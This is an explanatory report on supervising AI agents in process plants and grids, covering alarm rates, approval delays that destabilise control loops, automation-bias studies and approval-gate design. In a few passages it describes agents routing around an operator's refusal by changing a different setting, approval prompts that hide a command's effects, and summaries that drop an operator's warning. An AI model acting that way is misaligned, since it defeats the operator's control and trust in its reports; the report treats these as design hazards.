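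In 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London overflowed for about forty minutes before the explosion, according to EHS Journal's *Buncefield Process Safety Report*. That was probably long enough for somebody to stop the flow, but nobody detected the overflow in time. A level sensor had failed, so the high-level alarm never sounded, and an independent switch that should have shut off the flow failed too, as Akintoye and Harrow describe.

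### How much credit an operator gets

When process-safety engineers add up the protection that each safeguard provides, they count little for a human response. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, sets out the usual limit. An ordinary safety alarm with an operator's response can count as reducing risk by a factor of up to 10, which means assuming that it fails at least once in every ten times it is needed. A company that claims a larger reduction has to treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety instrumented system, which must meet stricter requirements.

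Suppose a fault on the methanol column would lead to a fire once in 10 years if nobody intervened. Crediting the operator's response lowers the estimated frequency to once in 100 years. If the company's target is once in 10,000 years, other safeguards must reduce the frequency by another factor of 100.

The one-in-ten figure covers the whole chain, including the sensor, the alarm and the valve. If the sensor and alarm fail twice in 100 demands and the valve three times, the operator can fail only about five times in 100 before the chain misses its target.

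The factor of 10 is best read as a limit on what a company may claim, rather than a figure derived from a particular shift's performance. ISA (2016), the automation engineers' society, points out that human performance can be estimated but not calculated. HSE excludes the operator's own reliability from its guidance and warns that the methods for estimating it require expertise. By the same reasoning, a plant that relied on an operator to catch an agent's dangerous actions should claim no more than a factor of 10 for the operator's response, and only if the operator gets a separate warning and enough time to respond.

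Engineers disagree about how much time is enough. Akintoye and Harrow cite EEMUA's alarm guide for a minimum of about 20 to 30 minutes. The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a less authoritative engineering web page, gives 10 to 15 minutes as typical when the operator can act from the control room. The same site's *Guideline of Human Protection Layers* gives 30 minutes for the control room and 60 for work in the plant. One company might therefore automate a response that another, with identical equipment and equally good staff, leaves to its operators.

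### Thirty minutes in a nuclear plant

Nuclear regulators have made a similar convention a design rule. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation explains its version in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). If a fault develops in less than about 30 minutes, safety systems should start automatically and work without human help. Designers must size the equipment accordingly, for example by providing enough cooling water to last until people have had time to think.

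ONR bases its 30-minute rule on the premise that mistakes are most likely just after an event begins, when operators face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. It does not present 30 minutes as the time operators need. The International Atomic Energy Agency guidance that ONR quotes suggests 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 for actions in the field.

Regulators also start the clock at different points. ONR starts it when the control room receives an indication that a safety system is needed, while WENRA, the association of western European regulators, starts it at the initiating event. If a leak takes ten minutes to set off an alarm, the operators have 20 of WENRA's 30 minutes left.

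ONR's timeline shows how the rule works in a safety case. Suppose a fault occurs and the alarm sounds one minute later. The designers may not count on any operator action until minute 31, even if a simulator exercise shows that the crew would be ready at minute 12. If the action takes ten minutes, it finishes at minute 41, and the plant must be able to stay safe without it until at least then. If the crew needs 40 minutes to understand the fault, the designers must allow 40, because the rule sets only a minimum.

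Operators may still start a safety system before it starts automatically, or try to repair one that has failed. But they should not be able to switch off a correctly working safety system while the signal that triggers it persists.

ONR accepts shorter times for some simple jobs. A crane driver is already controlling the load, faces few possible faults and can always respond by stopping the crane. Someone supervising an agent on a distillation column is in a different position, because the agent has been doing the work, many faults are possible, and stopping the agent may not be the right response.

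The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also considered a time criterion. For a 1982 cost-benefit estimate, recorded in *Item B-17*, it assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 actions in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, and that automatic controls fail once in 10,000. These inputs were rough, and the commission called the estimate's uncertainty very large. In 2000 its staff closed the issue without a new requirement because they judged that better training, simulators, emergency procedures and plant examinations had dealt with it.

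The US nuclear industry has a standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), which covers how to calculate, validate and track the time for these actions. According to a summary of an earlier edition in GlobalSpec, a standards catalogue, the time intervals are minimums that a design must provide before it can rely on operators to act, not predictions of how fast they will respond.

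### Why approving every correction can destabilise a loop

These conventions cover a person responding to a single event. But if a person must approve every action a controller takes, the approval delay becomes part of the control loop.

Take the level of liquid at the bottom of the methanol column. It is an integrating process: if more liquid flows in than out, the level keeps rising until something changes. A controller that uses only the proportional term of the PID formula moves the outlet valve. Let y be the distance of the level above its target, k the speed at which the level changes per unit of valve movement, K the valve movement per unit of error, and θ the dead time. Then

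dy/dt = −K × k × y(t − θ)

To find out whether disturbances die away, try a solution of the form y = e^(st). This gives s = −K × k × e^(−sθ). On the boundary between shrinking and growing oscillations, s is purely imaginary, so s = iω. Matching the sizes of the two sides gives ω = K × k, and matching their angles gives ωθ = π/2. The loop is therefore stable only if

K × k × θ < π/2, or about 1.57

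At the boundary, each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late and keeps the swing going instead of damping it.

If a person takes a time h to approve each correction, the total delay is θ + h. Suppose K × k is 0.5 per minute and θ is one minute. Without approval, K × k × θ is 0.5, well below the limit. With a five-minute approval, K × k × (θ + h) is 0.5 × 6 = 3, and the loop is unstable. Solving the equation for this case gives a swing that repeats about every 21 minutes and is five times larger each time. This can happen even if the operator agrees with every correction and every correction was right for the level at the time of the request. The longest approval that keeps this loop stable is about 2.1 minutes, and the loop would oscillate badly at approval times well below that.

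The derivation assumes a linear process, a purely proportional controller, and a continuous flow of corrections, each delayed by the same amount. With a real valve, the swings stop growing once it reaches fully open or fully closed, but the tank may overflow or run dry first. Many processes also settle by themselves and tolerate more delay than a tank does. A controller can partly compensate for a known delay, but people's response times vary. Recalculating the correction at the moment of approval would avoid using a stale measurement, but the operator would then be approving a value that nobody had seen.

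Another remedy is to make the controller respond less strongly to errors. To bring the product back to 0.5 with a six-minute delay, K × k has to fall to a sixth of its old value. The plant can then keep the approvals, but a steady increase in the inflow leaves the level six times as far from its target.

It is better to leave the fast loop automatic and have a person approve changes to its set point. Suppose an agent adjusts the set point of the column's temperature loop to correct the product's composition. The PID controller holds the temperature without waiting for approval. If the agent removes 5 percent of the remaining composition error each minute, its gain is 0.05 per minute. The temperature loop and the column take three minutes to respond, treated here as a pure delay, and approval takes another five. The gain multiplied by the total delay is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, which is low enough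 for the composition loop to be stable.

The slower loop has a limit too. With the same numbers, it becomes unstable once approvals take longer than about 28 minutes, so a supervisor who checked requests every half hour would be too slow. Delay in approving a one-off change of set point, such as a switch to a cheaper grade of product, costs money but can't set off an oscillation, because the change involves no repeated corrections.

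### The supervisor as a queue

So far the approval time has been a fixed five minutes. In practice it depends on how many other requests the supervisor has. The simplest model has one reviewer who takes requests in order, with requests arriving at random and review times that vary randomly around an average (exponentially distributed, in the standard model). If λ is the number of requests per hour and μ the number the reviewer could handle when working without a break, the average time from request to decision is

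W = 1 / (μ − λ)

A reviewer who needs two minutes per request can handle 30 an hour. The average delay is 6 minutes at 20 requests an hour and 20 minutes at 27. The delay more than triples with a third more work, even though the reviewer is still idle for six minutes of every hour. At 30 requests an hour, the queue grows without limit.

At 20 requests an hour, about 8 percent take more than 15 minutes, much longer than the average, and a time budget has to allow for those. If every review took exactly two minutes, the averages would fall to 4 and 11 minutes, but either would still be far too long for the level loop above, which could tolerate only about two minutes. The model also assumes that requests arrive randomly at a steady average rate, whereas alarms and requests tend to come in bursts after a fault.

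*Introducing ROADS* (2025) reports an experiment with remote operators of automated vehicles in which waits also rose with the number of requests. Vehicles stopped at road works waited longer on average for an operator to begin helping when there were more requests. The average wait per request also depended on how the operator gave instructions. It was shortest with a method called path planning and longest with one called trajectory guidance. A plant could likewise shorten its queue without adding staff by changing what it asks the supervisor to do.

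Robotics has a related formula for how many machines one person can look after. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to spend on it. The fan-out, the largest number of machines, is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can in theory supervise 11 agents, because ten can run while the person attends to the other one.

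In a simulated rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage at once, of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. Since fan-out is the inverse of the share of time that one robot demands, even the robot that could plan took up about 43 percent of a person's time. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises work by Olsen and Wood, who found that the benefit of adding simulated robots in a search task levelled off at about eight. They expected that number to depend heavily on the task.

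Fan-out is a poor staffing target for a plant because it assumes that machines need attention one at a time. Eleven agents that each need attention every 22 minutes produce 30 requests an hour, the rate at which a queue of random requests grows without limit. Seven agents would produce about 19, and each request would take an average of between five and six minutes to resolve, including the wait. The formula also omits the time a person needs to remember what each machine was doing, and it doesn't account for a fault that affects all of them at once. A distillation column also keeps boiling while it waits for attention, whereas a robot can often stop.

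### Minutes and seconds in the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. It was the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by investigators convened by ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators. The record is detailed enough to compare how fast the operators acted with how fast the grid changed.

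Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Shunt reactors, which are large coils connected to the grid, lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. In Spain, operators switched them by hand. The table combines clock times from the investigators and the Spanish government's report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate. Operators arrange lower exports to France, connect lines and disconnect four reactors because the voltage has dipped |
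| 12:16 to 12:25 | Oscillations return. Operators cut exports again, connect more lines and disconnect four more reactors |
| 12:26 to 12:28 | Voltage has risen. Operators reconnect five reactors |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Voltage at the Olmedilla substation climbs from 413 to 428 kV |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, with the loss of 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:18 | Two further groups of trips remove 727 MW and 928 MW |
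| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 to 12:33:24 | The last links with France fail |

People were in the loop for almost half an hour and had an effect. Operators telephoned their French counterparts within about a minute of the first oscillation, and their measures damped both main oscillations. Gouverneur (2025) explains in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* that these measures also raised the voltage. It stayed within the operating range. Disconnecting the reactors had made sense while the voltage was low. The Spanish government lists eight reactors as disconnected, and only three of them are among the five that operators then reconnected.

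At 12:32, about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected. ENTSO-E's panel found that operators could not connect the rest in time because manual switching needed too much processing. The voltage climbed for 57 seconds before the first major trip. Each loss of generation then removed more reactive power absorption, which raised the voltage further and caused more trips. The loss of step came only 22 seconds after the first major trip, which is too short for an approval gate or veto window of useful length.

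The equipment limited some of the operators' decisions. They looked for a power station in the south to help control the voltage, and the fastest needed an hour and a half to connect. At 12:26 they confirmed it for 14:00. Even if they had decided instantly, the station would have connected more than an hour too late, because nearly all of the delay was the time it needed to connect.

People may have had better opportunities to act hours earlier. A generating unit in Andalusia that was due to run all day on the 28th became unavailable the evening before. Another unit replaced it overnight, but Gouverneur recounts that in the morning the Spanish grid operator assessed the system and decided it needed no replacement unit for the rest of the day. Whether that unit would have prevented the blackout is uncertain. But Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that in the panel's simulations,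 larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade. People can arrange such reserves when they have hours to act.

Operators also had trouble seeing how much reactive power they needed. According to pv magazine's account of the final report, they had no real-time display of the gap between what the system required and what generators were supplying. Faster switching would not have given them that information.

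Manually operated reactors were one of several causes of the blackout. Many renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power to the voltage, some conventional generators supplied less voltage control than expected, and some protection settings disconnected plants too early. The panel assigned no liability, and the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, responded that it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026).

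Both countries' automatic load-shedding systems disconnected customers as designed, but they were built mainly to respond to falling frequency and could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. The panel recommended automatic control of the reactors and defences against fast voltage changes. Requiring an operator to approve each switching action would restore the delay that the panel wants to remove. Operators could still decide in the morning how much reactor capacity to hold in reserve and which power stations to keep running.

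## Monitoring and analysis: watching and diagnosing

An operator who oversees an agent depends on what the plant measures and how the screens show it, just as Spain's grid operators did when they could not see the shortfall in reactive power.

### What reaches the screen

In a control room, the distributed control system (DCS) shows operators trend lines, a list of alarms, and mimics, which are diagrams of the equipment with live readings. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a small version built for experiments. It simulates a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, with six sections, three displays and 80 alarms. Each alarm on the list has a tag, a time and a plant section, and the operator can silence the sound or acknowledge the alarm. The paper also notes that the mimics at Buncefield overlapped and hid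 some critical alarms.

The DCS usually raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a threshold chosen by an engineer, such as 85 °C on a methanol column tray that should be at 90 °C. Siemens (2021), in a guide to the American alarm standard ISA-18.2, stresses that every alarm should require a response. Engineers should not configure an alarm that the operator could ignore without harm. By that rule, an agent that has cut the feed within its limits should log the action without raising an alarm.

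Siemens blames ignored alarms on faulty hardware, wrong settings and several kinds of nuisance alarm. A chattering alarm switches on and off as a noisy reading hovers around its limit, and a fleeting one clears before anyone can respond. Cascading alarms are harder to remove because each one is correct. Suppose the steam supply to the column's reboiler fails. Steam flow drops, tray temperatures fall one after another, pressure drops, liquid collects at the base and the product goes out of specification. The engineer who set an alarm on each measurement had a reason to do so, but together the alarms give the operator perhaps ten messages about one fault, and the one about the steam supply may already have scrolled off the screen.

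### Milford Haven and the alarm targets

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, too many alarms made the operators' response less effective, and the control panel graphics gave them no overview of the process. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

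The alarms and the missing overview made each other worse. Without an overview, the operators had to work out what was happening from individual alarms and readings, and one of the readings they needed was false. An agent connected to the same control system would have received the same false valve position. It could have sorted the alarms much faster than a person. It might also have detected that the flow did not match an open valve, but only if its designers had given it a flow measurement.

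Two documents now set the usual targets for alarm rates: ISA-18.2 and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of a guide known as EEMUA 191. Emerson, which sells control systems, gives these typical figures for one operator:

| Measure | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Alarms per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Alarms per 10 minutes, on average | 1 to 2 | Over 3 |
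| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | Over 10 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |

ABB, another supplier, quotes a stricter target from EEMUA 191 of less than one alarm in ten minutes during steady operation and under ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. In the definitions reproduced by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), an alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. It ends only when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

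According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, these targets, including a ceiling of 12 alarms an hour, come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees that wrote them.

Averages can also hide dangerous bursts of alarms. Suppose a console is silent all day except for one ten-minute burst of 120 alarms, or one every five seconds. A day has 144 ten-minute periods, so the average is 0.83 alarms per period, which meets even the stricter EEMUA rate. The console also meets the target for time spent in flood, at about 0.7 percent of the day, so only the peak count shows the burst.

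Many plants have struggled to meet the averages. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), a study by an industry consortium, covered 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals. In normal operation, about a third of the consoles had less than one alarm per ten minutes, about a quarter had one or two, and the remaining 40 percent or so exceeded the manageable level.

Sorting alarms by importance seems to help most when many go off at once. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared four groups of 23 people, mostly chemical engineering students, on the formaldehyde simulator. The first group had plain white alarms and paper procedures. The second had the same procedures, but its alarms were coloured yellow, orange or red by priority. The third also had the procedures on screen, and the fourth had AI advice as well. Everyone handled three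 faults: a failed pressure controller, a failed nitrogen supply, and a cooling failure that set off a flood of alarms and could overheat the reactor within the 18-minute session.

The colours made little difference in the first two faults. In the flood, the group with colours made fewer errors and kept the reactor stable for longer, although its settings were less accurate by the paper's measure. The paper makes about 30 comparisons between these two groups, so one or two should look significant by chance, and the difference in errors was not large enough to rule out chance. But participants clearly noticed the lack of priorities. When asked how well the system helped them tell priorities apart in the flood, those with white alarms gave a median rating of 1, the lowest possible, while those with colours gave 5.

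### Long quiet watches

Too few alarms can also be a problem. In laboratory watch-keeping tasks, people detect fewer rare signals as a session goes on, and much of the decline usually comes in the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement.

These tasks are much simpler than control room work. A volunteer typically stares at one display, waiting for a faint, brief signal, with nothing else to do. An operator has telephone calls, logs and set points to deal with, but most faults stay visible until somebody fixes them, and audible alarms greatly reduce the need to watch the displays. The laboratory results are therefore weak evidence of how often operators miss an alarm. They are more relevant to faults that raise no alarm, such as a thermometer that drifts by a tenth of a degree each day.

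An agent is likely to make this kind of watching a larger part of the job, because it handles the small disturbances that used to keep the operator busy. A plant that meets its alarm targets may also go for long stretches without an alarm. When one does sound, an operator who has not adjusted the column all night has to understand immediately what is happening.

Training can counter part of this. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process with an automatic alarm and diagnosis system. During training, some of them experienced faults that the system missed, while the others were only told that it might fail. The first group became less complacent about the alarm function and made fewer omission errors, which means overlooking a fault because the system did not flag it. A plant could copy this cheaply by leaving out some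 alarms in simulator exercises.

### What people notice and instruments miss

Instruments cover only what an engineer decided to measure. An operator walking past the methanol column may smell a leaking flange, hear a pump rattle or see liquid on the floor beneath a joint that has no sensor. At Milford Haven, somebody at the valve might have been able to see that it was shut. Such observations are valuable because they do not pass through the control system, so a fault there cannot corrupt them.

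The cooling fault in the formaldehyde simulator shows how the control room and the field depend on each other. The control-room operator first adjusts a cooling-water setting, but this does not fix the fault. Analysis at the console cannot replace a visit to the equipment, so a supervisor sends a field operator there while the control-room operator keeps the reactor temperature within limits.

Some vendors now collect what people notice and feed it to their agents. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a company press release from September 2026, describes four agents that work together. One looks for unusual patterns across thousands of instruments before ordinary alarms go off. Another advises on causes and remedies, using engineering documents and operating procedures. A third records operators' observations as voice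 notes or text, and the fourth drafts a summary for the next shift. ControlRooms says its technology is live at more than 30 plants. The release makes financial claims but does not report how often the advice is right.

Recording operators' observations is a good idea, since many would otherwise reach the next shift by word of mouth or not at all. Summarising them is a weaker idea, and the handover should keep the operator's own words. If an operator reports a faint smell of solvent near a pump and the agent summarises the night as "no significant issues", the next shift loses evidence that no instrument could supply.

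### From an anomaly to a decision

When monitoring turns up something odd, the next step is to work out the cause and whether it calls for action. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* how the advice software for the formaldehyde plant does this. The software uses a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities that links possible faults to readings and actions and is updated as new readings arrive. They built most of the diagram from equations that describe the plant's physics.

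In the nitrogen fault, too little nitrogen flows into the methanol tank to fill the space left by the methanol that the pump removes. The pressure drops, and air can enter and form a flammable mixture. The software detects that the flow is lower than it should be under automatic control and first diagnoses a failed control valve. Ten seconds later, the new readings do not fit that diagnosis, so it changes the diagnosis to a failed primary supply and recommends switching to the backup. The backup takes two minutes to start, so the software also recommends slowing the pump in the meantime so that the pressure falls less quickly.

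The software gets exact settings from a reinforcement-learning agent. In the pressure-controller fault, the influence diagram gives a range of 4 to 7 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour, and the agent's output is 5.6. If the agent's number falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range. This is a sensible way to use a network that nobody can interpret, although a bad sensor could cause errors in both models at once.

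For a few seconds, then, the software misdiagnoses the nitrogen fault, and an operator who acted immediately would start working on the valve. The screen should mark early diagnoses as provisional and show when they change. An operator who sees only the latest diagnosis can't tell whether it is firm or has already changed twice in the past minute.

The most likely cause does not settle what to do. The influence diagram scores each action a by its expected utility,

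EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | evidence)

where the sum runs over the possible causes h, P is the probability of each cause given the readings, and U is the value of taking the action if that cause is the true one.

Suppose a tray on the methanol column reads cold, even though the steam valve is nearly fully open and steam flow is up. The cause is either a richer feed or a thermometer that reads too low. The operator can cut the feed now, or hold the steam steady and check a neighbouring tray. The table gives illustrative costs instead of utilities, so the lowest figure is best.

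| Action | Cost if the feed is richer (85% likely) | Cost if the thermometer is wrong (15% likely) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the feed | 1 | 20 | 3.85 |
| Hold the steam and check | 3 | 2 | 2.85 |

Cutting the feed is a serious mistake if the thermometer is wrong, because the column keeps overheating, so checking is the better choice even though a richer feed is nearly six times as likely as a bad thermometer. Checking remains better as long as the chance of a bad thermometer is above 10 percent. Suppose the neighbouring tray is at its normal temperature. If that would happen 90 percent of the time with a bad thermometer and 5 percent with a richer feed, the probability of a bad thermometer rises from 15 to 76 percent.

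A screen that showed only "probable cause: richer feed" would have named the likelier cause but still steered the operator towards the worse action. To check the advice, the operator needs to see both possible causes and a reading that would tell them apart. That reading must come from a different sensor, not from a trend line that depends on the suspect thermometer. The operator also needs to know how old the readings are and which alarms the software has hidden as consequences of the supposed cause. The time budget must cover the check, including any wait while the supervisor deals with other requests.

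### When the advice is good

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students used software to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant. With the software, they made 25 percent fewer errors and took 25 percent less time to decide.

In the formaldehyde simulator, the AI panel shows the probable root cause, sometimes before any alarm, and a shortened procedure that changes with the state of the plant. In the two simpler faults, Amazu and colleagues found that the group with this panel reacted and recovered faster, and had fewer alarms, than the group with only on-screen procedures. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. The error rate did not differ significantly in any of the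 three faults, but with 21 people left in each of these two groups for the analysis, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The results are still better evidence that the advice saved time than that it prevented failures, and they show no clear benefit in the flood, when operators would most want help.

Faster responses may come with poorer understanding of the situation. Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 25 people who had the panel with 23 who did not. The groups' ratings of their own understanding did not differ, but those with the panel scored lower when researchers questioned them during the task. The researchers suspect over-reliance on the advice. In contrast, Abbas and colleagues, with 47 participants, report that the system increased situational awareness.

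These papers use the same simulator and appear to share many participants, so their findings probably differ because of how the researchers measured and analysed awareness. The questions may explain part of the difference. Researchers asked people without the panel which alarm they would verify first and why, while the question list in Amazu and colleagues has alternatives for people with the panel, such as what the system's suggestion was about. A question about the advice gives people less opportunity to show that they understand the plant.

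None of this shows whether operators would catch bad advice. Abbas and colleagues treat the agent's settings as ideal and count a participant's distance from them as error. That is defensible in a simulator where the settings were good, but on a working plant it would count an operator's correct disagreement as error.

### When the advice is wrong

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin has studied wrong advice directly, using a simulation called AutoCAMS. Participants supervise a space capsule's life-support system, which normally controls oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically. When one of nine kinds of malfunction occurs, such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor, they have to identify the fault, send the right repair order and control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. An automated aid offers a diagnosis, and participants can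 verify most diagnoses by opening two to four specific readings. Each reading stays hidden until it is clicked, so the researchers can see exactly what participants checked.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21 percent and 75 percent of participants in two earlier studies followed an automated aid's wrong diagnosis, which is known as a commission error. The higher figure comes from a small experiment by Bahner and colleagues, so neither number is a reliable estimate for a control room. But people who followed the wrong diagnosis had generally not verified it properly, and only a minority of those who opened every necessary reading made the error.

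The training with missed alarms made people watch more closely but did not reduce commission errors. They learned that the aid could fail to sound an alarm, but apparently did not conclude that it could also name the wrong fault. Simulator exercises for an agent on the column should therefore include confident wrong diagnoses as well as missing alarms.

In the 2012 paper, Manzey and colleagues also examined whether it matters how much the aid does. In the first experiment, 56 engineering students worked either manually or with one of three aids. The first aid gave only a diagnosis, the second added a list of actions, and the third carried out the actions itself once the participant had confirmed the plan. All three improved performance and reduced workload. Automation bias appeared to a similar degree with all three, although the researchers had expected more of it with the more automated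 aids. But participants who had used the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual work when it failed.

Other studies they review reach different conclusions. Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. When the aid was wrong, the pilots did worse than they did with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that the diagnosis did not fit. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended a response. Rovira and colleagues found a similar pattern in military command decisions. But Lorenz and colleagues found that people checked more carefully when the aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it, although the time limit on the veto and the effects of practice make that result hard to interpret. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, later pooled the wider evidence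 on degree of automation.

Limiting an agent to diagnosis does not remove the risk, even though the operator still chooses the action. An operator who believes the agent's report that the feed has become richer will choose the action for a richer feed, even if the report is wrong.

### Do explanations help?

One popular remedy is to have the software explain its diagnoses, so that the operator can reject those based on bad reasons. Whether this works depends on why people accept wrong advice. The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests three ways this happens. Some people do not check every relevant reading. Others see a reading that contradicts the diagnosis but discount it. A third group open the right reading without taking in what it shows.

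An explanation could help operators who do not check the agent's diagnosis. If the agent attributes the cold tray to a richer feed and shows the neighbouring tray's temperature beside that claim, operators can check it at a glance instead of searching through the mimics. The AutoCAMS finding that full checking usually prevented the error supports this.

The remedy may not work for the other two groups. They already had the contradictory evidence, as the pilots did in the feel of the aircraft, so more information would not obviously have changed their minds. The formaldehyde panel result is also discouraging, because the panel gave people the root cause and they still scored lower when researchers questioned them about the situation. This evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments compared the same advice with and without an explanation.

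Explanations also tend to favour evidence that supports the diagnosis. To support a diagnosis of a richer feed, the software can cite the cold tray, the open valve and the higher steam flow. All three are true, but they are equally consistent with a bad thermometer. A more useful display would list the evidence that does not fit the diagnosis and name the next reading to check.

Experiencing failures may do more than explanation to keep operators checking an aid's diagnoses. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with the aid before it failed, and whether this was its first or second failure. Failures affected people more strongly than a run of good performance did. A plant could therefore schedule wrong diagnoses in the simulator at regular intervals, rather than rely on one warning during induction.

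The timing of the agent's advice also matters. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* reports two experiments in which time pressure made people's decisions worse. Advice could reduce this effect, but only if it came after the person had made an assessment. For the column, the operator could enter a suspected cause before the agent's diagnosis appears, and the software would then point out any disagreement. This takes perhaps a minute, which is acceptable for a fouled reboiler but too long for a fault that becomes dangerous within seconds.

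In the same experiments, however, people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. Having a person review every diagnosis can therefore make the diagnoses worse if the agent is very reliable and the person sometimes overrules it wrongly. For common faults that the agent has a long, well-tested record of diagnosing, the operator's attention is more useful in cases where the sensors contradict each other or someone in the plant has noticed something the agent could not measure.

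## Planning: approval before the machine acts

If the agent on the methanol column mistakes a faulty thermometer reading for a sign of richer feed, the operator can carefully check the size of its proposed feed cut and still approve the wrong plan. An approval gate therefore has to show the reasons for a plan as well as its actions, and give the operator time to check both.

### One plan at the gate

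At 14:00, with the steam valve almost fully open, the agent submits a plan to lower the feed by 5 percent in five steps over 25 minutes. The submission should begin by listing every setting the plan would change, with its old and new values. If the plan also lowers the reflux, the liquid that returns to the top of the column, that change should be listed next to the feed change, not on a second page.

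Next, the submission should give the predicted course of the plan, for example that the tray will start to warm within six minutes and reach 90 °C by 14:40. The operator can judge beforehand whether this is plausible, and the software can stop the plan if the tray is still cold at 14:10. The submission should also give the alternatives, including doing nothing, with a predicted result for each. Confidence is the hardest item to supply honestly. A language model can write "90 percent" without calculating it, so a record of how often similar plans went as predicted is more useful.

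Software agents sometimes ask for approval without describing the effects of the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports partly to user review. In 31 of those, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A user who approved a short, routine-looking script authorised whatever it contained. The equivalent in a plant would be a request to write 9.5 to a numbered tag, with no description of the effect on the process.

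The request then has to reach someone with the authority to answer it. A feed cut within the day's schedule can go to the console operator, but a plan that lets more methanol into the water changes a product limit and should go to a process engineer. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) moves such approvals out of each application and into a separate component. This would suit a plant with agents from several suppliers, because engineers could set the approval rules in one place. The separate component also makes approval harder to skip, provided every command has to pass through it.

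The operator may approve the plan, reject it or edit it. An edit creates a new plan, so the software should recalculate the predicted course before anything moves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that designers build agents to look for another route after a refusal. Suppose the operator refuses the feed cut because technicians are calibrating the tray thermometer, which makes its reading meaningless. An agent that takes this only as a ban on cutting the feed might respond to the same reading by lowering the reflux instead. The operator therefore needs at least two reject buttons, one for "find another way" and one for "leave the column alone".

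Finally, the plan needs an expiry, because an operator who approves it at 14:20 is relying on readings from 14:00. It could lapse after ten minutes, or as soon as the feed flow, pressure or tray temperature leaves the range that the plan assumed. The software should repeat the range check before each of the five steps, since the state of the column may change in the 20 minutes after approval.

### When nobody answers

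The plant can hold its settings, proceed with the plan or fall back to a state that engineers have tested in advance, such as a low feed rate. Holding can still be unsafe, because a tank with more flowing in than out keeps filling if its valves stay where they are.

A simple comparison of costs shows why one default cannot serve every plan. Let p be the chance that the plan is wrong, C₁ the cost of carrying out a wrong plan, C₂ the cost of holding when the plan was right, and F the cost of the fallback. The expected costs are

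proceed: p × C₁

hold: (1 − p) × C₂

fall back: F

The table applies these formulas to three plans, with illustrative costs and a fallback that always costs 5.

| Plan awaiting an answer | Proceed | Hold | Fall back | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the steam to save energy | 10% × 50 = 5 | 90% × 1 = 0.9 | 5 | Hold |
| Cut the feed to a column close to flooding | 10% × 2 = 0.2 | 90% × 40 = 36 | 5 | Proceed |
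| Raise the steam on the word of a suspect thermometer | 40% × 50 = 20 | 60% × 20 = 12 | 5 | Fall back |

The formulas assume that holding causes no loss when the plan is wrong. This assumption fails if the column has some other fault. Engineers should take p from past results, not from the agent's own estimate. If a missed answer could lead to a fire, none of the three defaults is adequate protection, and the plant needs an interlock or a safety instrumented system.

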